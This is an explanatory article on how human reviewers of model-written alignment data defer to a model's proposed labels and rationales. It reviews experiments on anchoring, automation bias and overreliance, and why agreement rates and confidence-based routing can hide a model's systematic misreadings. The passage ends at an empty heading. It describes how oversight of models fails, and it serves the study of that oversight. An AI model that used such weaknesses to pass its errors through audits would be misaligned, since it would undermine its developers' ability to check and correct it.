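# Anchoring of human auditors on model-written rationales and judgments

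## What does a human audit of model-written training data check, and when is it independent?

Developers train large language models partly on examples of good behaviour, such as a question with a suitable answer, or two answers with a note of which is better. People used to write most of these examples. Models now write a large share of them, and people often check them instead. In a human audit of model-written data, reviewers read some or all of the examples and decide whether each one shows the behaviour the developer wants. The developer hopes the reviewers' judgment will be independent of the model's, and whether it is depends a good deal on what they see before they form their own opinion.

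Alignment data is training data that teaches a model to act as its developers intend. A model can write this data itself. Given a written principle, it answers a question, judges whether its answer complies with the principle, and gives a reason. The judgment is the model's proposed label, and the written reason is its rationale. Self-generated alignment data is data of this kind used to train the same model or its successor. Anthropic announced in January 2026 that its model Claude builds such data from a long statement of values that the company calls a constitution. In *Constitutional adapters* (2026), a single model generated, rewrote and scored a whole training corpus.

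### An invented example: "always hedge"

In a hypothetical case, a developer gives a model the principle "Be honest about how certain you are", meaning that it should sound sure when it has good grounds to be and unsure when it doesn't. (Anthropic's constitution has a similar principle. It asks Claude not to convey beliefs "with more or less confidence than it actually has", and it counts needless caveats and deliberately vague answers as faults.) The model instead takes the principle to mean "always hedge", labels 10,000 items on that reading, and writes a fluent rationale for each.

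In one item, a user asks whether the Moon causes the tides. The response is "Many scientists think the Moon plays some part in the tides, though other factors may be involved and this view could change." The model proposes the label "complies", with the rationale "The response does not overclaim. It acknowledges that other factors contribute, which is accurate, and it leaves room for new evidence." The remark about other factors is true, since the Sun also raises tides, but the label is wrong because nobody seriously doubts the Moon's role and the response makes it sound doubtful.

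Many of the other labels are right. For example, an honest answer about who will win an election two years off should express uncertainty, so the model's reading of the principle yields the same label as the developer's. The two readings yield different labels only on questions with settled answers. A reviewer who happened to draw only open questions would correctly find no fault with those labels.

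### Two versions of the reviewer's screen

In a dependent review, the person sees the model's output first, then accepts or corrects it. In an independent review, the person records a judgment before seeing the model's label and rationale, or never sees them. For the Moon item, the screens for the two reviews might look like this.

| On the screen | Dependent review | Independent review |
|---|---|---|
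| Principle | "Be honest about how certain you are." | The same |
| Question and response | The Moon question and the hedged answer | The same |
| Proposed label | "Complies" | Absent |
| Rationale | "The response does not overclaim..." | Absent |
| Task | "The model judged that this response complies. Is this correct?" Accept, or change the label. | "Does this response comply?" Choose a label and note why. |

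The wording in the dependent column is close to what participants have seen in experiments. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 participants checked emissions figures from company reports. Each screen gave a figure "according to the AI" and asked whether it was correct. The researchers had actually prepared the figures by hand, including the errors, so they knew which ones were wrong and could measure two kinds of failure. Undercorrection is the share of wrong suggestions, like the Moon item, that a reviewer accepts. Overcorrection is the share of right suggestions that a reviewer rejects.

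Independence in this sense covers only the label and the rationale. Both have to be hidden, because the rationale gives the label away. The reviewer still reads a response that the model wrote, and still knows or guesses that a capable model produced the labels. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), which studies how people can oversee AI systems that know more than they do, points out that evaluators who cannot see a model's answer may still have a belief about what it is likely to be. The reviewers' instructions also have to give the principle in the developer's words, because a paraphrase written by the model would pass on the "always hedge" reading.

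Independent review also has drawbacks. *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?*, an essay on using human graders alongside a model that scores outputs, recommends against relying on either of two arrangements as they stand. People who merely correct the model's score tend to rubber-stamp it. People who grade first, without support, face slow and tedious work, interpret the instructions differently from one another, and shift their criteria as they go. An independent judgment can therefore be poor, but its errors don't come from the model.

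### Correcting items and finding a misreading

A developer might audit the 10,000 items for two reasons. The more obvious is to correct individual items, as when a reviewer sees that the Moon item has the wrong label and changes it. If the team has time to review only 500 items, the other 9,500 go into training unchanged.

The other purpose is to discover whether the model has misread the principle. The 500 items then serve as a sample, and the pattern in the wrong labels matters much more than any one label. Here the wrong labels all fall on settled questions and all favour the hedge. A developer who notices this can reword the principle and have the model label all 10,000 items again. Anthropic's constitution describes a similar remedy, which also depends on somebody first noticing the misunderstanding. The company writes more specific guidelines partly for cases where Claude "may be misunderstanding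 or misapplying the constitution", such as when Claude is too conservative with medical, legal or psychological advice.

Deference seems likely to do more harm to the search for a misreading than to the correction of individual items. A reviewer who accepts half of the model's wrong labels still fixes the other half, but the errors they catch can look like a few slips instead of a pattern. A model that misreads a principle also applies the same misreading 10,000 times, and a reviewer could easily mistake that consistency for competence. Beck and colleagues borrow from survey research the idea that people expect a system to be logical and so trust its suggestions too much, though they did not test this. The reviewer may also pick up the model's reading. Graders' criteria shift with the outputs they see, so after fifty rationales praising caveats, a reviewer may start to look for caveats too.

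Rationales can also help an audit, because they show how the model interpreted the principle. A reviewer who treats them as evidence about the model, rather than as advice about the item, might spot a reading such as "always hedge" sooner than someone who sees only questions and responses. This is a reason to show reviewers the rationales, but only after they have judged the items.

### Anchoring, automation bias, confirmation bias and overreliance

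Researchers have several names for the errors people make after seeing a suggestion, and anchoring is the oldest one relevant to audits. In *Judgment under Uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman (1974) observed that people often estimate by adjusting from an initial value, and that they typically adjust too little, so their answers stay too near the starting point. In one demonstration, they spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants to get a number between 0 and 100. Participants said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 in the group that started from 10 and 45 in the group that started from 65. Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

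People can also anchor on their own unfinished work. One group of students had five seconds to estimate 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, and another had five seconds to estimate the same product written in ascending order. The median estimate was 2,250 for the descending order and 512 for the ascending order; the correct answer is 40,320. An independent reviewer can therefore still be anchored by her own work, but nothing makes those anchors bias her in the same direction as the model's mistakes.

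The wheel gave participants no information, whereas a model's label is usually worth something, and a reviewer who ignored it entirely would often do worse. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, a study of pathologists who work with AI, describe a common measure of how far advice moves someone, the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

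Suppose a pathologist estimates that 40% of the cells in an image are tumour cells, the AI's figure is 60%, and she settles on 50%. She gave the AI's advice a weight of 0.5. A weight of 0 would mean she ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 would mean she adopted it fully. Rosbach and colleagues note that a weight of about one half is generally rational when the advice is well-intentioned and independent of the person's own estimate.

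That holds for a pathologist, whose aim is the best possible estimate. An auditor of training data has a different job, which is to test the model, and for that job even a sensible weight on the model's label is a loss. A verdict that is half the model's own makes a weak check on the model. (With a yes-or-no label nobody can go halfway, of course; the reviewer keeps her answer or switches.)

Automation bias is specific to machines and covers two errors. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA on cockpit decision aids, defines them separately. People commit an omission error when they fail to notice a problem because the automated aid did not detect it. They commit a commission error when they follow the aid's directive without checking it against other information, or despite information that contradicts it. Skitka had 80 undergraduates fly a simple simulator, and gave some of them a monitoring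 aid that announced events and recommended actions. She told these students that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges were always right. On six events the aid gave no alert, and students with the aid missed an average of 2.44, against 0.18 for students without it. On six others the aid gave a wrong instruction, and students followed an average of 3.92. Yet over all 100 events the aided group did better, with about 89 correct responses to the other group's 84. The students were not professional pilots, but their results show that an aid can raise average performance while badly lowering it on the cases where the aid fails.

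In the invented audit, a reviewer makes a commission error by pressing "accept" on the Moon item even though the principle and the response are both on the screen and do not fit together. An omission error could occur if the software highlighted only the items the model rated as doubtful. The model did not rate the Moon item as doubtful, so it would have no highlight and the reviewer would scroll past it.

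Confirmation bias is the tendency, with or without a machine involved, to favour information that supports what one already believes and to undervalue the rest. Rosbach and colleagues distinguish it from anchoring and automation bias, which involve undue reliance on a suggestion, because it works through selective handling of information. A reviewer who already believes the model is good at the task will count the phrase "other factors may be involved" as proper caution and overlook that the response never plainly says the Moon causes tides. Recchia and colleagues suspect that even highly trained evaluators may start with such a belief, if only because they wouldn't expect to be paid to evaluate an incompetent system.

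Overreliance is more an outcome than a mental process. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) defines it as reliance on language models beyond their warranted capabilities, which includes accepting incorrect outputs. For an audit, it is more useful to count only cases where the reviewer accepted a wrong output and would have done better alone. Identifying these cases requires knowing what the reviewer would have done alone. Rosbach and colleagues had each pathologist judge every image twice, once without the AI and once with it, and counted the cases where the pathologist abandoned a correct judgment after wrong advice.

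They reported that count as a rate of automation bias, though it fits the definition of overreliance just as well. The literature often blurs these terms, and some researchers treat anchoring as one facet of automation bias. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act describes automation bias as a tendency of "automatically relying or over-relying" on a system's output. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) notes that it is the only psychological bias the law names. The distinctions still matter for the design of an audit, because hiding the label until the reviewer has judged removes the anchor but not the reviewer's prior faith in the model, which can also influence an independent judgment.

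### Two explanations for a high agreement rate

Developers often summarize an audit by the share of the model's labels that reviewers left unchanged. If reviewers accept 97% of 500 labels, the labels may be that good, or the reviewers may have followed the model and would have accepted most of the bad labels too. The acceptance rate can't distinguish these cases, because the audit log has the same entry, "accept", for a reviewer who thought the item through and agreed as for one who only glanced at the rationale. The better the model is on average, the fewer chances reviewers have to show that they are paying attention.

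Adding a second reviewer doesn't guarantee that an audit is independent. Researchers often judge data by inter-rater agreement, the degree to which several people give the same item the same label. Beck and colleagues warn that this measure may overstate quality when all of the people saw the same machine suggestion. Two reviewers who both accept "complies" on the Moon item agree perfectly, but they may only be repeating the model.

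A low agreement rate also needs careful interpretation. If independent reviewers match the model on only 88% of items, some of the gap will come from tired reviewers and from honest differences over what the principle means. Someone has to read the disagreements to separate these from the model's errors. Reviewers' mistakes should be scattered across all kinds of questions, whereas the hypothetical model's misreading would show up as disagreement on settled questions like the one about the Moon.

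## How far does a proposed label move the reviewer?

Measuring how far a proposed label moves people requires knowing what the same people, or similar ones, would have answered without it. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, made this comparison in an experiment where crowdworkers tagged quotations by theme, some with a language model's suggested tags on the screen and some without. The share of the model's tags that a majority of annotators also chose was 40% when the suggestions were hidden and between 81% and 87% when they were shown.

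The quotations came from small group conversations in New York in 2022, in which residents talked about the pandemic and their decisions about vaccination. Community workers had already written a codebook of 20 labels under seven themes for these conversations. "Employers", for example, applies when a speaker mentions the workplace as a factor in a health decision. The researchers drew 200 quotations, and five annotators read each one and ticked every label that applied, or none. Reasonable people can differ on such labels. In a trial run with 15 annotators, agreement ranged from low to medium depending on the label.

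The control group did an independent review, with only the quotation and the codebook. Three other groups did dependent reviews, all with the same tags from GPT-4. One group saw the tags listed below the quotation under the words "Suggested tags:". Another saw the same list under "Suggested tags from AI:". The third saw the suggested tags already highlighted among the answer options.

To check whether the result depended on one model or one set of conversations, the researchers reran the plain list with tags from Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta. They also ran a control group and a plain-list group on 200 quotations from conversations in Boston, using a codebook of 41 labels.

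The two published versions give different numbers of participants. Schroeder and colleagues' abstract in the conference proceedings reports 350 annotators, the number needed for seven groups of 50. The preprint, from which the figures here come, reports 410. According to the preprint, the researchers reassigned some tasks, which may account for the extra people.

### Overlap between the crowd's tags and the model's

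For each quotation, the researchers took the tags that the model had suggested and worked out what share of them the crowd had also given. They then averaged over the quotations:

overlap = (model's tags that enough annotators also gave) / (all of the model's tags)

Overlap is the share of the model's suggested tags that enough annotators ticked, usually three of the five. Suppose GPT-4 suggests "Employers", "Incentives" and "Getting back to normal" for a quotation, and only "Employers" gets three or more ticks. The overlap for that quotation is one third. Tags that annotators add on their own don't change the figure, so overlap doesn't measure whether people repair the model's omissions.

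| Annotators who had to give the tag | Overlap with GPT-4, suggestions hidden | Overlap with GPT-4, suggestions shown |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% |
| All 5 | 8% | 28–38% |

The ranges in the last column cover the three ways of showing the suggestions. At the usual threshold, the three displays came within six points of each other, so it made little difference whether the screen mentioned AI. The highlighted labels had the clearest effect at the strictest threshold, where the share of GPT-4's tags that all five annotators also chose rose from 8% to 38%. Llama's tags influenced annotators somewhat less, with a majority confirming 65% of them when they were on the screen.

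These figures describe majority votes of five annotators, and the effect on each person may be smaller than they suggest. A majority vote smooths out individual carelessness, but it also enlarges any influence that acts on all five. Suppose each annotator, working alone, has a 45% chance of ticking any given tag that the model would suggest. Three or more of the five will then tick about 41% of those tags. If the suggestion raises each person's chance to 70%, a majority will tick about 84%. Real tags differ in how obvious they are, so this arithmetic only illustrates how a moderate influence on individuals can double what the majority confirms. Adding reviewers doesn't dilute the effect.

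### No time saved, but more confidence

Schroeder and colleagues preregistered a prediction that suggestions would make annotators faster. The control group took about 54 seconds per quotation, compared with about 78 for the groups given a list of GPT-4's tags, 66 for the group given highlighted labels, and 91 for the group given Llama's tags. Annotators who saw suggestions also had to rate how helpful they were, which may explain the extra time, so we can conclude only that the suggestions saved no time.

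In all the New York groups with suggestions, annotators rated their understanding of the task and their confidence in their answers higher than the control group did. The study also included check questions, built from quotations on which nearly everyone in the trial run had agreed. Annotators failed 11.6% of these, and the rate did not change significantly when they had suggestions. The checks were too easy to detect a subtle loss of understanding, but the results make it unlikely that annotators were just clicking through. People who were paying at least ordinary attention still adopted most of the suggested tags. An audit team will therefore learn little about how independent its reviewers were by asking how confident they are.

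### The same model, scored against two answer keys

Researchers often treat a crowd's majority labels as ground truth when they score a model. Schroeder and colleagues scored GPT-4 against the control group's labels and then against the labels of people who had seen its suggestions. For each label, they used F1, which combines precision (the share of quotations the model tagged that also have the tag in the ground truth) and recall (the share of quotations with the tag in the ground truth that the model also tagged).

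F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is 1 when the model and the key match perfectly, and it is low if either precision or recall is low. As an invented example, suppose the model gives the label "Employers" to 10 quotations and the key gives it to 8, with 6 in common. Precision is 0.6, recall is 0.75, and F1 is 0.67. Now suppose a second crowd, with the model's tags in view, also gives the label to 10 quotations, and 9 of them are the model's. With this crowd's labels as the key, precision, recall and F1 are all 0.9, although the model's answers haven't changed.

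In the experiment, GPT-4's average F1 over the 20 labels was .47 against the control group and .79 against the people who had seen its tags. Llama's rose from .44 to .79 when scored the same way. The largest rise was on "Health Education & Support", where GPT-4 went from .20 to .76. On "Discussion of post-pandemic future", where GPT-4 and the control group already matched well, its F1 stayed at .81.

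If a developer reports how many labels reviewers left unchanged in a dependent review, that score is of the same kind, because the model's labels have shaped the key. Using another model's labels as the key may not help much either. When the researchers scored Llama against GPT-4's labels, the average F1 was .62, so the two models resembled each other more than either resembled the unaided crowd.

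### A different answer to the research question

Labels like these usually feed into a count, and the counts changed too. In a New York theme on personal motives for health decisions, the control group's most common label was not wanting to get the virus (21 quotations), then getting back to normal (16), and last "Basing decisions on data" (4). When annotators saw GPT-4's tags as a plain list, "Basing decisions on data" appeared 19 times and tied for second place. Human annotators had approved both sets of labels, but a health department with the first set would conclude that few residents talked about evidence when they explained their choices, while with the second it might commission more leaflets full of statistics.

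Schroeder and colleagues suggest that a model may sometimes attach a different concept to the same label, and that people who see its tags then shift towards that concept. In the invented audit, that would mean reviewers adopting the "always hedge" reading.

None of this proves that the assisted labels were worse. An annotator with 20 labels to consider can overlook one, and a suggestion may remind her of it, so some of the extra tags may have been right. The best standard in the experiment was the control group's majority vote, which was itself noisy. Schroeder and colleagues could therefore measure only how far the suggestions moved the labels, whereas Beck and colleagues planted errors in their suggestions and could count how many were accepted. We still don't know whether the suggestions improved the labels. But an audit is meant to test the model, so it is weakened when suggestions move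 the reviewer, even towards the correct label.

### Experts with something at stake

Schroeder and colleagues caution that crowdworkers may be especially easy to influence, and that people who know the subject might be harder to influence. In *The LLM Effect*, Choi, Akter and colleagues (2024) worked with four experts in international policy, who analysed transcripts of interviews about AI policy in India.

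The experts first decided which topics the interviews covered. Two of them worked from the transcripts alone and found 14 and 21 topics, which they merged into a list of 27. The other two also received a list of 22 topics from GPT-4 and transcripts it had already marked up. They agreed on 12 topics, most of them from the model's list, which they edited mainly by grouping or deleting topics. All four then agreed on a final list of 20. Five of those topics were missing from the model's list, including "Policing & Surveillance", which the experts defended adamantly although it took up only about 6% of the text. A proposed label can pull people towards a wrong answer, and a proposed list also seems to discourage them from looking for what it omits. A list of possible faults could have the same effect on reviewers in an audit.

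Next, the experts assigned the 20 topics to the paragraphs of four new transcripts. Each expert did one transcript unaided and another with GPT-4's assignments in view. Choi and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement that two raters would reach by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Average kappa between expert and model was 43.9% without the suggestions and 71.5% with them, and it rose on all four transcripts, by 9 to 48 points. Excluding one expert who had been interrupted, the experts covered 225 words a minute with suggestions and 96 without, an increase of 133.5%. The experts thought aloud as they worked, and those with the model's labels at first questioned how general the labels were but grew more comfortable with them over time.

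The researchers report a very small p-value for the difference in agreement, but they calculated it over 176 paragraphs in each setting, all from the same four people. Each transcript also went to a different expert in each setting, so some of the gap on any one transcript may come from differences between the experts. The study is good evidence that a proposed label can sway experts, but it doesn't reliably show how strong the effect usually is.

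A larger test of expert annotation suggests a more moderate effect. In *Large Language Models Are Effective Human Annotation Assistants*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) studied the staff who compile the Global Terrorism Database, a record of attacks drawn from news reports. For 212 sets of news documents, the experts filled in nine variables, such as the country, the target and the number of people killed, sometimes with a model's answers available. When the answers were available, the experts adopted them about 60% of the time and worked 25% faster. But experts who had not seen the model's answers still agreed with them over 55% of the time, nearly as often as the experts agreed with one another.

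The 60% is weaker evidence of reliance than it seems, because the 55% suggests that the experts would have reached most of the adopted answers unaided, although the two percentages don't measure quite the same thing. Adoption rates for individual variables need the same caution. Experts took the model's answer for the country 92% of the time, presumably because the country of an attack is seldom in dispute, and its answer for the precise location 40% of the time. Gu and colleagues attribute the difference to definitions: the country is rigidly defined, whereas a "location" might be a region or a single building. A high adoption rate on an easy item is almost no evidence of deference, so an audit also needs an estimate of how often reviewers would have agreed with the model unaided.

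### The same annotators, with and without labels

Most of these comparisons are between the work of different people. Francis, Leuzinger and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT, why can’t anyone afford a house?*, had the same annotators work under both conditions. The annotators read social media comments about the housing market and labelled how concerned the writer was, which factors affected affordability, and what the writer thought made matters better or worse. They labelled comments by themselves in the first round, then corrected labels that a language model had already attached in the second.

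The annotators agreed much more in the second round, and the distribution of labels and the combinations in which they occurred changed significantly. The model's labels did not shift similarly, which suggests that differences between the two rounds' comments did not cause the change. Practice might have caused it, since the annotators always worked unaided first, and people who have labelled one batch together may agree more on the next. But practice would not obviously change which labels they preferred. Francis and colleagues conclude that pre-annotation makes annotators converge and reduces the subjectivity that the task was meant to capture.

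### Earlier evidence from grammar

Linguists met the problem of convergence earlier, on a task where the answers are much less a matter of opinion. They had long used software to tag each word in a text as a noun, a verb and so on, and had people correct the output. In *Influence of Pre-annotation on POS-tagged Corpus Development*, Fort and Sagot (2010) annotated parts of the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of grammatically analysed English, both from scratch and from various automatic starting points. They found that pre-annotation improved the quality of the result and that even a fairly inaccurate tagger saved time. Pre-annotation also introduced biases, which they thought annotation projects should take into account.

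Berzak, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations*, found a clear anchoring effect when people edited a program's parses, which record how the words of a sentence depend on one another. The edited parses were of lower quality than ones people had produced themselves. Scoring a parser against annotations that began as parser output also made it look better than it was. This is the same problem as the inflated F1 score, but with older software and in a task where annotators have detailed rules to follow. Subjectivity may make the effect larger, but the effect can evidently occur without it.

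The two linguistic studies disagree on whether pre-annotation helps or harms quality, and the answer may depend on how good the software is and how carefully people check its output. *Pre-annotation Matters*, by Bernhard, Beiner and Hoff, compared three automatic starting points for annotating an Alsatian dialect and found that annotators adjusted their correction effort to how good they thought the pre-annotation was. This helps reviewers when a tool is visibly poor, but a fluent modern model rarely looks poor, even on the items it gets wrong.

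It is hard to know how the results with language models would change today. Schroeder and colleagues used a version of GPT-4 from late 2023, and Choi and colleagues used one from early 2024. A stronger model would probably match unaided annotators more often, which leaves less room for its suggestions to change their labels. People might also follow it more readily when it is wrong, and none of these experiments compared weak and strong models closely enough to show which effect is larger.

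### Agreement between reviewers who saw the same suggestion

When two people label an item separately and agree, their agreement is some evidence that they are right, because otherwise both must have made the same mistake. That evidence is weaker if both saw the same suggestion, as the two reviewers of the Moon item did.

Suppose a model labels 100 items, with only two possible labels, and gets 20 wrong. Two reviewers who are each right on 90 items and make their mistakes independently will agree on about 82. If they see the model's labels and accept them all, they will agree on all 100 items but be right on only 80. Real reviewers fall between these extremes, but any shared tendency to accept the model's labels raises agreement, including on the items where the model is wrong.

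Chance-corrected measures such as Cohen's kappa don't remove agreement caused by reviewers following the same model label. They estimate chance agreement from how often each rater uses each label, then count any remaining agreement as genuine. Two reviewers who both follow the model to a wrong label are therefore counted the same way as two who both understood the item. Schroeder and colleagues note that researchers who treat such a figure as a sign of reliability would need to be confident that the model's suggestions are more correct than human judgment, but audits are done because nobody yet has grounds for that confidence.

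The lost disagreement may also have been useful. If five independent reviewers split three to two over whether an answer is suitably cautious, the principle may be ambiguous and need rewriting. If the same five people saw the proposed label "complies" first, they might well all agree, and the developer would have no reason to look at the wording again.

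## Does the model's explanation help reviewers catch its errors?

In most experiments on this question, people who read a model's explanation accept more of its wrong answers as well as more of its right ones, even though a careful reader should notice bad reasons and might then be less swayed by the model's label. Showing people the sources that the model consulted, without its conclusions, has worked better, at least for factual claims.

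In the experiment closest to an audit of model-written data, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025, *Human-AI Complementarity*) asked crowdworkers to check the accuracy of individual sentences that Google's Gemini model had written for its users. An AI fact-checker had already examined every sentence, and the researchers varied how much of the fact-checker's work each worker could see.

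### Ten versions of the same screen

Jain and colleagues collected 1,918 sentences from answers that Gemini gave in late 2023 and early 2024. Three specially trained raters judged each one, and their majority verdict served as the correct answer.

The AI fact-checker was a version of Gemini that the researchers had trained to work in five steps. It split a sentence into separate factual claims, searched the web for each claim, and picked out word-for-word quotations as evidence. It then wrote a short explanation for each claim, citing the quotations, and judged the claims and the sentence as a whole. The researchers ran it 50 times on every sentence, discarded the badly formatted runs, and took the most common verdict. The confidence score was the share of the remaining runs that reached this verdict. These scores matched the fact-checker's accuracy fairly well.

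The output always had the same parts, so the researchers could show some and hide others. They formed ten groups of about 72 raters each. One group had no help from the fact-checker but could search the web themselves. A second saw the fact-checker's search results, and a third saw those results and the quotations it had selected. Six groups saw various combinations of its reasoning, its judgments (the proposed labels) and its confidence score. The last group saw two full outputs without confidence scores, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was inaccurate. Every screen that included help also had warnings that the material could be misleading.

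The group that saw only search results and quotations reviewed independently in the sense used so far, since its members never saw a label or a rationale, but the model had chosen what they read.

### Results where the fact-checker was unsure

The researchers focused on 280 sentences on which the fact-checker's confidence was 62% or lower. The fact-checker was right on only 60.5% of these, compared with 87.7% of the full set, so a rater who just copied it would do badly.

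| What raters saw | Accuracy on all 280 | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence, reasoning and judgments | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

The 45% is arithmetic from the other figures. Raters who were right on 86% of the sentences that the AI got right, and on 69.8% overall, must have been right on about 45% of the rest. (A figure caption puts the unassisted group at 69.3% overall, but 67.3% fits the split between right and wrong cases.)

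Quoted evidence helped raters when the fact-checker was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong. Adding the reasoning and judgments raised accuracy further on the sentences the AI got right, but lowered it far below the unassisted level on those it got wrong. Adding the confidence score gave a similar pattern, with 84% accuracy when the AI was right and again a significant drop when it was wrong. Raters who saw a judgment with no reasons or score also did slightly worse on the AI's errors than raters without help, but that difference could easily be chance. On the scale the researchers used for their statistics, the drop was more than twice as large when reasoning accompanied the judgment. So the reasoning seems to have made raters more likely to follow the AI's judgment.

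The groups shown reasoning and judgments also saw the same kind of quotations as the evidence group. When the fact-checker was wrong, the quotations could still be accurate and relevant, and raters who saw only the quotations could use them to reach the right answer. When a conclusion appeared beside the quotations, many raters apparently read them as support for it.

The evidence group's advantage is less certain than the harm from reasoning and judgments. Evidence was the only one of nine kinds of help that significantly raised accuracy over the full 280 sentences (p = .023). Even if none of the nine worked, roughly one experiment in five would produce at least one result that strong by chance. The harm on the AI's errors had p-values below .001 with and without the confidence score.

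### Convincing explanations for wrong answers

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, had found much the same pattern with a weaker model and harder claims. They gave 80 crowdworkers 20 claims each, half of them true. The claims came from a game in which players used Wikipedia to write claims that would fool readers. For each claim, ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, read ten relevant Wikipedia passages and wrote a paragraph explaining whether the claim was true. It was right about 78% of the claims.

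| What participants saw | Accuracy when ChatGPT was right | Accuracy when ChatGPT was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 61% | 49% |
| Ten Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| The passages and the explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Explanations for both answers | 73% | 56% |

Guessing would have been right about 50% of the time, so people who read a wrong explanation did worse than chance. The averages don't show this. Participants were right on 74% of claims with explanations and 73% with passages, and they took one minute per claim with explanations and two and a half with passages. A developer who looked only at those averages would choose the explanations, but reviewers in an audit are there to find the claims that the model got wrong.

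Participants who trusted a wrong explanation often said that it looked convincing, particularly when it quoted the passages, or that they knew nothing about the topic. Those who caught the error mostly did so because the explanation contradicted itself. For example, ChatGPT rejected the claim that the judge Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York, then explained that he had died in Osterville, Massachusetts, and that his grave was in the Bronx. Stronger models probably contradict themselves less often, which would leave reviewers without their most common clue.

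Both teams also tried showing participants the case for each answer. Si and colleagues found that two opposing explanations raised participants' accuracy from 35% to 56% where ChatGPT was wrong, but lowered it from 87% to 73% where ChatGPT was right. Overall, participants did no better with both explanations than with the passages alone. They tended to pick the better-argued side, and ChatGPT could argue well for false claims. For example, it defended a false claim about the baseball manager Joe Torre by stating that he ranked third in career wins, when he ranked fifth.

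In Jain and colleagues' version, raters who saw two opposing outputs were right on 64.9% of the 280 sentences, slightly below the unassisted group. They didn't overrely on the fact-checker, but they didn't benefit from it. The researchers note that the screen with both outputs had twice as much text as the next longest, so raters may have stopped reading, and that the model had not been trained to argue for both sides. The result is therefore weak evidence of how well a more carefully designed debate might work.

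### Sending only the uncertain items to people

Jain and colleagues also proposed giving these 280 sentences to people in practice. Under their scheme, the developer accepts the AI's verdict when its confidence is above a threshold and sends the rest to human raters. The AI alone was right on 87.7% of all 1,918 sentences. Accuracy rose to 89.3% when several unassisted raters voted on each of the 280, and to 91.3% in a separate wave where raters saw quoted evidence. The whole gain comes from the 280 sentences, about 15% of the total, on which the majority vote of raters with evidence was right 84.5% of the time and the AI 60.5%.

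Some of that gain may not carry over to other settings. The researchers chose the threshold on the same sentences they used to measure accuracy, which tends to inflate the result. They also let people who had taken part before join the evidence wave, and they acknowledge that practice may have helped those raters.

Routing by confidence would be a poor way to discover that a model has misread a principle, because the confidence score measures how consistently the model reaches the same verdict. In the invented audit, the model would probably label the Moon item "complies" in nearly every run, so its confidence would be close to 100% and no person would see the item.

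Assistance also helped less once raters had more experience. In a later wave, Jain and colleagues drew on the same pool of people, who had by then done more fact-checking. Unassisted raters were right on 74.1% of the 280 uncertain sentences, up from 67.3%, and quoted evidence no longer improved accuracy significantly. Raters who saw all the assistance, including judgments and confidence scores, were right on 70.0%, significantly fewer than those who worked alone. The waves weren't randomized against each other, so practice may not account for the whole rise in unassisted accuracy, but this doesn't affect comparisons between screens within the later wave. The later results may be the better guide for an audit team that selects and trains its reviewers.

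### Persuasion or checking

Explanations had a mixed record before chatbots wrote them. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, observed that earlier studies reported benefits from explanations when the AI was much more accurate than the people it advised. In those cases, anything that makes people defer to the AI will raise their scores, and the best policy would be to use the AI alone.

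The researchers therefore chose tasks on which the AI and unaided people were about equally good, and recruited 1,626 participants. Some judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, with the words that most influenced the AI highlighted. Others answered logic questions from the American law school entrance test, with a short argument for the AI's answer. No known automatic method produced good arguments for these questions, so the researchers wrote them by hand, including plausible ones for wrong answers.

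On beer reviews, unaided participants were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. Participants who saw the AI's answer and its confidence reached 89%, and those who also saw an explanation reached 88%. Explaining the AI's preferred answer generally raised participants' accuracy when the AI was right, but lowered it on beer reviews and logic questions when the AI was wrong.

On the book reviews, by contrast, participants who saw explanations did 5% better when the AI was wrong than those who saw only its confidence. Bansal and colleagues suspect that the AI's mistakes on these reviews were obvious to most people, who then learned to discount its advice. If so, the study's design helped them learn, because they saw after every answer whether they had been right. Reviewers of training data usually get no such feedback, since nobody yet knows the right label.

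In a review of this literature, *In Search of Verifiability*, Fok and Weld (2023) propose a rule that could separate the explanations that help from those that don't: an explanation helps a person decide only to the extent that it lets them verify the answer. For example, if an AI reports only that a maze has a route from the entrance to the exit, a person must either trust the AI or solve the maze. If the AI draws the route, the person can follow it and see whether it crosses a wall. Most explanations in the literature don't allow this kind of check. Highlighted words, for example, indicate what influenced the AI but not whether its answer is right.

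Fok and Weld list 29 experimental tasks from earlier studies. By their classification, the explanation let people check the answer in five of them, and in all five the person and the AI together did better than either alone. In 21 of the other 24, the team did not do better than both, and in the remaining three it did, but just as well without explanations. The table illustrates the theory well but is a weak test of it, because Fok and Weld classified the tasks themselves after the results were public. One of their five successes, a study of a quiz game, also appears in Bansal and colleagues' list of studies in which nobody had shown that the team beat the AI.

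Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that overreliance is a choice people make by weighing the effort of checking against the likely benefit. They point out that in earlier experiments, reading the explanation took about as much effort as doing the task, so explanations gave people no reason to check. In five studies, 731 participants solved mazes with a simulated AI. When the maze was easy, people overrelied equally with and without explanations. When it was hard, explanations saved real work and reduced overreliance. The reduction was larger when the explanation was easier to follow, and people also overrelied less when a correct answer earned them more money.

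### One easy rationale and one hard one

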